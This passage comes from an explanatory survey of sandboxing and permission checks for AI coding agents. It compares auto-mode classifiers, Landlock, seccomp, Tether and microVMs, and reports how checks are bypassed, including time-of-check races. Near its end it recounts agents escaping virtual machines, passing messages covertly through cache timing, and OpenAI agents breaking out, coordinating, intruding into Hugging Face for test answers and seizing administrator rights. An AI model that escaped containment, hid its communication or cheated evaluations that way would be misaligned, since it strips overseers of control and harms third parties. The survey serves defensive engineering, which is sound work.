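The first premise is open to challenge because real computers are finite and real commands have time limits. With a time limit, the question becomes decidable, since one can run the program until the time is up and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle shows that, for some programs, a check that is always right must take about as long as running the program in a sandbox until the limit. The proof again uses a program that runs the check on itself and does the opposite of what the check predicts, so any answer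 given much sooner is wrong.

Hard cases may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% broke a rule like the developer's. Nearly all of those broke it within a few dozen steps, and a 128-step trial run caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour the simulation could determine. Agents don't write random programs, but the result is consistent with the proof, which depends on a program built to defeat the check. Rice's theorem therefore has little bearing on honest mistakes, but it matters when an attacker, or the agent itself, can write code with the check in mind.

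### Refusing what the check cannot analyse

A check can give up the fourth premise and refuse every program it cannot analyse. Linux does this with small programs that users load into the kernel, where a verifier admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle states the requirement as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P is the set of all safe programs, O is the set the check must allow, and A is the set it does allow. This is possible whenever some set between O and P is simple enough to recognise, and the theorem rules it out only if O must contain every safe program.

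*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no procedure can decide a policy, every guard that never admits a violation also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. How much this matters depends on which outputs are blocked. Pérez-Acle also tested a crude guard of this kind on miniature programs. It refused any program that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs, and admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

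In Li's tests of ShellPlan with real agents, ten models completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without a check and 74 with one. With the check, the six frontier models completed 56 of 60, because they could usually rewrite a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepted. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40. Strict checks should therefore reduce task completion less as agents improve.

Test runs are a harder problem, because a test runner executes whatever code the project contains. A strict check has to refuse the developer's `pytest` command every time, whether or not anyone has added malicious code to the tests. She can exempt the command, but then the guarantee no longer covers test runs. She can also review refused commands herself, but then the outcome depends on how carefully she reads them.

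### How people and auto mode compare

People do not read permission prompts carefully. According to Anthropic's August announcement, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object when the question seems worth their time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which asked software practitioners about their decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of trust.

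*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on files. Users who approve actions automatically can still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

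Anthropic tested people and auto mode on the same commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were probably more careless than they would be at work, because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and auto mode.

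Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic had tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

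| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it took a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the repository's history.

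Outside firms have since tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks against the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without an approval step, so this result reflects the models' resistance more than the classifier's performance.

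### Why an independent test found far more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse figures in April. They wrote 128 requests for routine administration, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Every request made the user's aim clear, but many left the exact target unclear. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only one of several similarly named jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers checked each against a fixed list of permitted targets.

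| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

File edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's figures. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that version control makes them easy to review. In this test, the project folder held files that recorded jobs and stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command, it edited those files. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. The test environment made these edits more likely by leaving out commands, but projects whose files control live servers have the same gap.

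The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did receive, which the file edits do not explain. These actions were harder to judge by design than Anthropic's 52. Anthropic's came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already found them conspicuous. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier would often have needed the list of jobs and their owners to tell them apart. The agent got that list as tool output, which Anthropic withholds from the classifier to protect it from prompt injection. The classifier did somewhat better on commands with many targets, missing 77.6% of unsafe actions under the broadest requests and 94.4% when the request named a single target.

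False alarm rates differ for a similar reason. Nearly every action in the stress test was close to a forbidden one, while most of an employee's 10,000 ordinary calls are not. The share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when requests touched production systems. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

Auto mode blocked a smaller share of actions as they became harder to judge: about 94% of the synthetic leaks, 89% of the obviously dangerous commands, 83% of the overeager actions and 30% of the actions with an ambiguous target. It recognises dangerous kinds of action well but often can't tell whether the target belongs to the user. Later versions may do better, since Anthropic now shows the classifier some of the repository's state before a destructive command. Nobody has run the ambiguous tasks with human reviewers, but a developer who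 reads the prompt and knows her own jobs could well do better than the classifier on them.

### What text checks do well

A text check can compare an action with the reason for it. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the engineer had asked for. At the level of system calls, the command for either role would have appeared as an encrypted message to the same cloud provider.

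A text check can also give the agent a usable reason for a refusal. Auto mode returns the reason with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands the decision back to the user. After a false alarm, therefore, the agent usually needs just one more attempt. With CARE in place, agents that could retry solved 65.3% of a set of harmless tasks, the same share as without it. However, an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

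Finally, the decision comes before the command runs, which matters most for irreversible effects. In another incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the command before the report became public and asked the user what to do.

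## Confining processes at the system-call boundary

The operating system can let tests run and refuse only a file deletion they attempt, whereas a text check has to refuse every test run or none. To delete a file on Linux, a program has to call the kernel, usually through `unlink` or the newer `unlinkat`, and supply the file's path. The kernel looks up the path, checks the caller's rights and removes the name from its directory. Several mechanisms can stop the call before the name is removed.

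### One deletion under five mechanisms

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network. Inside a mount namespace, a sandbox can make the whole disk read-only and then mount the project on top as writable, as OpenAI (2026) does for Codex, its coding agent. When the planted line tries to delete the developer's file, the kernel follows the path to a read-only mount and returns the error "Read-only file system". The sandbox could also leave the home directory out of the view, so that the file's path doesn't exist there. A network namespace without an outside connection also stops the leak, because the test has no route to any server.

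Seccomp acts earlier, when the call enters the kernel. A process installs a filter, which its descendants inherit and cannot remove. For each call, the filter receives the call's number and the numeric values of its arguments, and returns an action, such as allowing the call, making it fail or killing the process. The argument to `unlink` is a pointer, the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot read the memory at that address. It can therefore block only every deletion or none, and blocking them all would break most test suites, which create and delete temporary files.

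Seccomp is more useful when a filter can decide from a numeric argument alone. The call that creates a network socket takes the kind of network as a number, so a filter can refuse internet sockets and allow local ones. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as one tool for people who build sandboxes.

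Landlock lets a process give up rights without needing an administrator. The process lists directories and what it may do beneath each, and the kernel then refuses those operations everywhere else, for that process and all its descendants. They can tighten the rules later but not loosen them. The kernel checks the rules after looking up the path, so they apply to the file itself and not to a string. If the tests may remove files only beneath the project and the temporary directory, they can still clean up, but the planted line fails with "Permission denied".

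AppArmor, a Linux security module, checks access at the same stage, but an administrator writes the rules. A program's profile lists the paths the program may read, write or run. This suits a web server, which needs the same files every day, better than an agent whose limits should change with each project.

A security module can also interfere with a sandbox. Codex and Claude Code build their Linux sandboxes with Bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in new namespaces. Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which let someone without administrator rights set up such restricted views. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default AppArmor policy has prevented Bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. Anthropic recommends exempting only Bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is simpler but removes more of Ubuntu's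 protection.

Finally, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel after the verifier mentioned earlier has proved them safe. A program attached at a tracing point records the deletion, which is how AgentSight collects its events. To refuse the deletion, the program can attach at a security hook, where AppArmor and Landlock also run their checks. An eBPF program can also keep tables in memory, which lets it apply rules that depend on earlier events.

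Seatbelt, the macOS counterpart to these mechanisms, checks operations against a profile that the sandbox supplies when it starts a command. Under Seatbelt, the deletion would fail with "Operation not permitted".

### The gap between check and use

A filter that followed the pointer would have to read the path from the program's own memory, which the program can change at any moment. Suppose a check reads the path, finds a temporary file inside the project and approves the deletion. Before the kernel reads the path to perform the deletion, another thread of the same program replaces it with the path of the file in the home directory, so the kernel deletes a file that the check did not approve. According to the Linux kernel documentation, seccomp filters are immune to this kind of race because they cannot follow pointers.

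In 1996 Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and colleagues at Berkeley built Janus to confine the helper programs that web browsers used to open downloaded documents. Janus used a Solaris debugging facility to pause a helper at a system call while a separate process checked whether the call was allowed. Niels Provos's Systrace (2003) moved the simple decisions into the kernel and left the rest to a process outside it. Systrace could also draft a policy by recording the system calls a program normally made.

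Tal Garfinkel, who had worked on a Linux version of Janus, described the race over arguments and other practical problems with such tools in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003). A checker outside the kernel has to keep its own record of what the kernel already tracks, such as the current directory and the open files, and its decisions go wrong when the two records differ. Programs can also reach a file indirectly, through a link or through another process that opens it for them. Even a correct refusal can do damage, for example when the checker blocks a program's attempt to give up administrator rights and the program carries on with them.

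In 2007 Robert Watson showed that attackers could exploit the race in practice. Watson bypassed three system-call wrappers, including Systrace, even on single-processor machines, and argued for placing such checks inside the kernel.

Security modules check the same file that the kernel acts on. When a program makes a call to delete a file, the kernel copies the path once, finds the file, runs the modules' checks on it and then deletes it, without rereading the program's memory in between. But the rules have to be simple enough for the kernel to apply, so a Landlock rule can't depend on a language model's output or on what the user requested.

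Linux also offers supervised calls, in which a seccomp filter pauses a call and passes it to another process to handle. The manual page, available as CS50's *seccomp unotify*, describes the feature as explicitly not intended for implementing security policy. If the supervising process approves a call and lets the original continue, the kernel reads the program's memory again, which reintroduces the race between checking a call's arguments and using them.

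### Sandlock's division of labour

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that supervises calls without reopening this gap. The sandbox also runs without administrator rights, which is why Wang and Zheng did not build it on eBPF security hooks. It handles each rule according to when the information needed to apply it becomes available. If that information is available before the program starts, such as which directories the program may write to, Sandlock turns the rule into a Landlock or seccomp rule that the kernel enforces alone. If the decision depends on details of the call, such as the address a program connects to, a filter passes that kind of call to a supervisor. When neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

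When a program opens a connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection on the program's behalf. The original call never resumes, so changing the program's memory afterwards has no effect. Starting a new program is harder, because the process has to make that call itself. Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter the memory holding the call's arguments, then reads the arguments and lets the call proceed. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. Events passed to a custom rule never contain file paths, which Sandlock leaves Landlock to check.

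This arrangement allows the limits to change during a run. Installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests usually doesn't. Software that embeds Sandlock can register a function that withdraws network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts. The planted lines could then read the cloud key but couldn't send it anywhere. Wang and Zheng caution that such a function may recognise a program by its name, which hostile code can change. A name can therefore be used as a cue to tighten the limits, but the limits in force before the cue have to be safe too.

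Sandlock adds little overhead. On an ordinary workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the Redis database handled as many requests inside the sandbox as outside it. The median round trip for supervised network messages rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, but that hardly matters to an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for each reply from its model. Python, make, Node and pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

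There is less evidence on how well Sandlock confines a hostile program. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories and connecting to a host that wasn't on the list, and all ten gave the result the policy required. These checks show that the rules work as designed, but nobody tried to break the sandbox. At about 7,000 lines of code, Sandlock is at least small enough for a person to read, which is Anderson's third requirement. But the kernel is thousands of times larger, and Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel flaws. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Sandlock's memory limits are also better suited to buggy programs than to hostile ones. It requires Linux 6.12 or later.

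### Refusing a call or killing the process

A sandbox that refuses the deletion returns an error to the program, which can keep running. The developer would probably find one failed test in the output, and the agent could read why it failed. A monitor that only records calls can at most kill the process, and by then the file may be gone, as in Joos and Pradel's experiment.

Killing the process can still prevent harm that takes several steps. The cloud key isn't leaked until the process that read it sends it out, so a monitor that kills any process that opens the key may prevent the leak, provided it acts before the upload. Killing a forbidden program as it starts also works, because the program hasn't done anything yet. When a single call completes the harm, as with a deletion, only refusing the call is reliable.

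Landlock and seccomp also can't enforce rules about several steps, such as the one about the cloud key, because they check each operation separately and keep no record of earlier ones. If they let the tests read the key and use the network, they can't stop the tests from sending the key to a stranger.

### Rules that remember earlier events

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) presents a monitor for such rules. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and traces the command's system calls, while a local proxy holds every outgoing request. It translates the calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload, and checks these against a policy. It forwards a held request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. At the end, it either applies the file changes to the real disk or discards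 them.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it and uploads the report again. Both uploads use the same command and produce the same kind of upload action, so a check without a memory has to treat them alike. Tether allows the upload before the copy and refuses the one after it, because it tracks data with labels, as ActPlane does, and updates them as data moves:

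- When the agent reads file f: T ← T ⊔ σ(f)
- When the agent writes to f: σ(f) ← σ(f) ⊔ T
- When a command copies f to g: σ(g) ← σ(f)

Here σ(f) is the label of file f, from public to secret, T is the strictest label among everything the agent has read, and ⊔ picks the stricter of two labels. A policy can then allow the agent to upload f to an outside server only if T ⊔ σ(f) is public. Each copy carries its label, so the upload restriction still applies if the agent passes the data through temporary files. The full rule for copies also takes account of the destination directory.

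With the cloud key labelled secret, Tether would drop the poisoned test's request to the unknown server. It would also discard the run's file changes, so the deletion would never reach the developer's disk.

The experiments used a policy of 24 rules written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees about the policy for runs of any length, including that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network. These proofs cover abstract actions, so whether Tether derives the right actions from the system calls has to be tested.

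System calls don't show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes the script copied data between them and gives the second file the first one's label. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. A recursive `grep` search, for example, opens every file in its path, including secret ones, even if nothing in them matches.

To measure both kinds of error, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5:

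| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts. It also applied the written policy inconsistently and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, 17 from searches like the one above, and 7 from requests to undeclared hosts.

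The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action and represent it in its policy language, which leaves out background processes, databases and attacks that consist purely of harmful content. Sistla and colleagues also used a language model to refine the policy, testing drafts on traces from the benchmarks, so new tasks would probably produce more errors of both kinds.

In a separate trial, an agent instructed to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. By then, the researchers had fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which are additional names for the same file. This trial, too, counted only actions within Tether's scope. The prototype is slow because it traces calls with a general-purpose debugging tool, and Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF as a faster replacement.

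### The default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code

Commercial coding agents use simpler rules without a memory. The settings below come from Anthropic's documentation and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Permissions*:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off |
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter for local sockets |
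| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Native Windows | A separate Windows sandbox | No sandbox |
| Network for commands | Off | Through a proxy that starts with no permitted domains |
| Read-only inside the project | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Claude Code's settings, editor and shell start-up files, git hooks and git configuration |
| If the sandbox can't do its job | Refuses rules it can't enforce | Runs commands unconfined, unless the user has set it to exit |

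Codex's limits, like Claude Code's, apply to any process a command starts, and OpenAI mentions test runners by name, so Codex would also stop the planted deletion. By default, Codex also lets commands read most of the disk, including the cloud key, but it blocks network access so they can't send the key off the machine. If the developer turns on network access without setting domain rules, her commands can reach any server. The cloud version of Codex installs packages with network access on and the user's secrets available, then removes the secrets and works offline by default.

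Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex was using Landlock with seccomp on Linux in November 2025, but OpenAI now keeps Landlock only as a fallback. One likely advantage of the change is that a mount namespace can leave the project writable and mount `.git` again as read-only. This is awkward with Landlock, which grants rights to a directory and everything beneath it.

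When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may run it again outside. Normally the user or auto mode's classifier has to approve the retry, but an existing permission rule that allows the command also approves it. Suppose the developer has allowed `pytest`. The sandbox blocks the deletion, the test fails, and Claude reruns the tests outside the sandbox without a prompt, which deletes the file. Anthropic provides a setting that turns off these retries, and using it is advisable for anyone who relies on the sandbox.

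### Why disguising the command does not help

Chen and Lin found that most denylists miss some equivalent of the command they forbid. An agent can delete the developer's file with `rm`, with a Python script or with a program it has just compiled, and it can quote or encode the command until no parser recognises it. Whichever method it uses, some process has to ask the kernel to remove the file, and that request must lead to the file's real path for the kernel to act on it.

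Several different calls can still have the same effect. A program can destroy a file's contents by removing the file, cutting it to zero length or moving another file over it. The newer io_uring interface accepts requests through shared memory, without a separate system call for each. A list of forbidden calls can therefore have gaps, as a denylist of commands can, although there are far fewer system calls than commands and they change slowly. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by carrying out the same file operations through many randomly chosen mechanisms. Tether blocks io_uring entirely. Read-only mounts and Landlock depend less on such a list, because the kernel applies them to the file whichever interface the request came through.

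### What system calls do not reveal

The sandbox has to let the tests change the project's files, and it has no information about an action's purpose, so the planted line could still delete those files. Under Codex's defaults, `.git` is read-only, so the developer could recover everything she had committed. Claude Code leaves most of `.git` writable to let the agent commit, so the planted line could also delete any history that exists only on her laptop.

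Confinement at the system-call boundary also cannot check the meaning of what a program writes, as in AgentSight's example of the login module. Sistla and colleagues estimate that checking 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other requires reading the content. They suggest adding a language model for those cases, with guarantees that would hold only to the extent that the model judged correctly.

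Files written by a sandboxed command can also do harm after the command ends. Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that agents in four coding tools could stay inside their sandboxes and write files that trusted programs outside later acted on, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

OpenAI warns users about this risk in build steps, package hooks and start-up files. The read-only paths inside the project give only partial protection, because they cover only the files that a vendor thought of, and some dangerous files have to stay writable. A coding agent must be able to edit tests, for example. If it adds the planted lines to a test, the sandbox contains them whenever the agent runs the suite, but they run with all the developer's rights when she types `pytest` in her own terminal to check the work.

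## How well container boundaries have held

Landlock, seccomp and read-only mounts can all block the planted deletion, but the host's kernel enforces all three. If the test file also contained an exploit for that kernel (code that takes advantage of a flaw in it), the exploit could remove these limits and gain administrator access to the developer's laptop. Operators who worry about this choose among three boundaries: an ordinary container, a container with a second kernel such as gVisor, and a microVM.

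### What has to be correct

A container is a group of ordinary processes that have a restricted view of the system but share a kernel with everything else on the machine. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) compares sandbox boundaries by the code an attacker can reach. It counts about 340 Linux system calls, of which the default filter in Docker, the best-known container software, blocks 40 to 50. The rest give access to a kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, where a single flaw may be enough to let an attacker out of the container. Isolation also depends on the container's settings and on its runtime, the program that sets it up, which is usually runc.

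gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the agent's programs and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It handles about 200 system calls itself and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host, while a separate helper process deals with files. An attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw that the remaining calls can reach.

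A microVM runs the agent's programs on their own complete Linux kernel. The processor separates the virtual machine's memory from the host's, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still controls only the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines), the monitor (a program that imitates devices such as a disk and a network card), or the processor. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, imitates very few devices to keep its code small. Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor, has more features, such as adding memory to a running machine and direct access to a graphics processor, and each adds code that could contain a flaw.

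| Boundary | What must fail before an attacker reaches the host | Result of a flaw in ordinary kernel code, such as file handling |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, the runtime or the settings | Can expose the host and every container on it |
| gVisor | The Sentry, and then the host's defences against it | Usually out of reach, because the Sentry handles the call |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the monitor or the processor | Exposes only the virtual machine |

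### Published exploits against Docker

The best-documented test of ordinary containers dates from 2018. In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues took the 400 newest Linux exploits from a public database, 100 in each of four categories, and kept 223 that might work against a container. They then discarded most of the near-duplicates and any exploits that failed even on ordinary Linux, which left 88. Of these, 50 (57%) worked against Docker with its default settings.

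That figure is a poor measure of escapes because it combines two experiments. In the first, Lin and colleagues put a vulnerable program, such as a web application, inside the container and attacked it from outside. All 31 exploits for taking remote control of such a program succeeded, but an attacker who controls the program has not yet escaped the container. In the second, they ran exploits against the kernel from inside the container.

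The results for privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains full administrator rights and can then switch off the container's limits, are more informative. Only 4 of 37 such exploits worked. The defences that stopped the others overlap, so one exploit can appear in more than one row:

| Defence | Escalation exploits stopped, of 37 |
|---|---|
| Reduced administrator rights, seccomp, and AppArmor or SELinux | 32 |
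| The same, after granting the right to administer the network | 25 |
| Namespaces and limits on resources | 8 |

Much of the protection came from reduced rights. Linux divides the administrator's power into 38 separate rights called capabilities, a word that security researchers usually use for unforgeable references, which these are not. Docker grants a container 14 of them by default, so an exploit that becomes administrator inside the container gets only those 14. Some services also need the right to administer the network, and adding it raised the number of successful exploits from 4 to 11. All 11 obtained their new rights through the same kernel function, and a check that Lin and colleagues added there stopped every one with negligible overhead.

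The researchers deliberately installed vulnerable kernels, so these numbers measure how much a container helps once the kernel has a flaw. They probably overstate this protection, because the exploits were written for ordinary Linux. Some failed only because they altered the container's own copy of a system file, and an attacker who knew about the container would have chosen a different target.

### Closing off unused system calls

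A kernel flaw is harmless to the host if no program in the container can reach it. Two 2020 projects by Ghavamnia and colleagues therefore blocked system calls that a container's programs never use. The first, Confine, runs a container briefly to find out which programs it starts, analyses those programs and their libraries for every system call they might make, and writes a seccomp filter that blocks the rest. In tests on 150 public Docker images, Confine blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls for more than half of the images, which put 51 known kernel flaws out of reach.

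The second, temporal specialisation, removes access to system calls that a server needs only while it starts. Once the server begins answering requests, a stricter filter applies and can forbid starting new programs. Across six popular servers, this neutralised 13 more kernel flaws that could lead to privilege escalation than earlier methods that apply one filter throughout.

Both methods depend on knowing in advance which programs will run. That is reasonable for a web server, but a coding agent installs packages, compiles code and writes programs, so a filter that allows everything it may legitimately do has to be broad. The idea of separate phases suits agents better. An agent's harness could apply a narrow filter while the tests run and a wider one while the project builds, much as Sandlock can cut off network access when a test runner starts. Even with such a filter, the permitted calls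 can still reach flaws in the host's kernel.

### The price of a second kernel

gVisor's cost depends on how often a program makes system calls. Young and colleagues, in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), found that simple calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times and opening a file as much as 216 times. gVisor has since changed considerably, including a faster default way of intercepting calls from 2023, so those ratios are a poor guide to the current version. The order of the costs is more likely to have lasted. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* still names heavy disk and network use as the weak point in 2026, and considers the overhead usually acceptable for scripts and tests. A large test suite that opens thousands of small files would suffer most.

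A microVM has to start a kernel before it can run anything. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker began running the user's program in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. On a disk capable of more than 340,000 small reads per second, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each performed only about 13,000. Operators can avoid most of the startup time by saving the state of a prepared machine and restoring copies of it in milliseconds.

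For a single agent, a 125-millisecond delay is about as long as a fast reply from the model, so speed is rarely a good reason to avoid a microVM. The overhead matters more to a company that creates thousands of short-lived environments, each with its own kernel and memory.

### Settings, runtimes and kernels

*Towards Improving Container Security* traces container escapes to bad settings, flaws in the runtime and flaws in the kernel. Each calls for a different remedy.

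The operator is responsible for a container's settings. Developers sometimes turn on Docker's privileged mode to run a second sandbox inside a container, because the inner sandbox needs one administrator right that Docker withholds. But privileged mode also removes the seccomp filter, every other limit on administrator rights, and the restrictions on devices. The two layers together can then protect the host less well than one ordinary container would.

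Flaws in a container runtime can let a process escape its container even if the kernel works as intended. *Towards Improving Container Security* examined 59 published flaws in 11 runtimes and found public demonstrations of nine escapes, affecting five of the runtimes. All nine depended on some part of the host that the runtime had left accessible inside the container. A runc flaw from January 2024 was similar, because runc had failed to close a reference to the host's file system before it handed control to the container. Three more runc flaws, published in 2025, involved races while runc was mounting directories, which could let a container write to protected paths on the host.

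A container's settings can determine whether a runtime flaw can be exploited. In 2019 researchers found a way for a container to overwrite the runtime runc. *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* explains that this worked only where the container's administrator was also an administrator on the host, as is normal in Docker. Containers that mapped their administrator to an unprivileged account were safe. The developers of LXC, another container system, did not register the flaw as an LXC vulnerability because they already considered containers without such a mapping unsafe.

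An operator can fix a runtime flaw by updating one program, but fixing a kernel flaw usually requires restarting the whole machine, and every container on it is exposed until then. gVisor and microVMs help most during this period, because they keep the agent's calls away from most of the host's kernel. They don't protect against careless settings. If the developer shares her home directory with a microVM so that the agent can reach the project, the poisoned test can delete her file and read the cloud key without escaping the microVM.

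### A virtual machine against a capable agent

In February 2026, *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* still described the flaws that let an attacker out of a microVM as "rare and highly prized". Six months later, Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits tested the virtual machine he normally used for sandboxing, a full-featured one that runs on the monitor QEMU. He gave an agent built on GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, the task of getting out and reading a file on the host. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, counted three escapes:

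| State of the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel not fully updated | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, with no public exploit | The host crashed after about an hour |
| All Debian updates installed | A known flaw in a networking library, and a bug that its developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and library, with unneeded features removed | Three previously unknown flaws, and one kernel fix that Debian had not shipped | Escape, in a run of about 12 hours |

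The first case was a crash, not a completed escape, although Dinaburg had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work. He tested one machine with an old version of Debian and started the agent on the host, which let it learn about the system it was attacking. These choices made the task easier, but they do not account for the third result, in which the agent found new flaws in current software with almost no help from Dinaburg, who mainly restarted the computer.

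In the test, the agent found a print server with a known flaw on the host, but AppArmor prevented it from completing the attack.

Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) approvingly quotes Dinaburg, who blamed the amount of code that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes. Even a display adds code to attack. This supports the reasoning behind Firecracker, which leaves such features out, but there is little evidence on how much that helps. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports only that Firecracker gave some containment and that vulnerabilities remained.

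OpenAI had its own agents attack its research environments in the autumn of 2026. They found ways out of virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). In a separate experiment, OpenAI asked agents in different microVMs to exchange made-up secrets without a network or shared writable files. The agents did this through the timing of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the microVMs shared. Such a channel gives an agent no power over the host and requires a cooperating partner on the same hardware, but it shows that agents can communicate between microVMs without breaking out of them.

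### Whether sandboxing is enough

On 30 September 2026, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) to assess both sides of this dispute. The post begins with an incident at OpenAI. Around April, agents in the company's training and evaluation systems started looking for a way onto the internet. Their only permitted exit was a server that supplied software packages. By late May they had found a series of previously unknown flaws in it, and they also used it to leave each other messages and divide up work. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to a test they had been set.

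OpenAI missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and did nothing. In early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, the company rebuilt the machine but didn't fix a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

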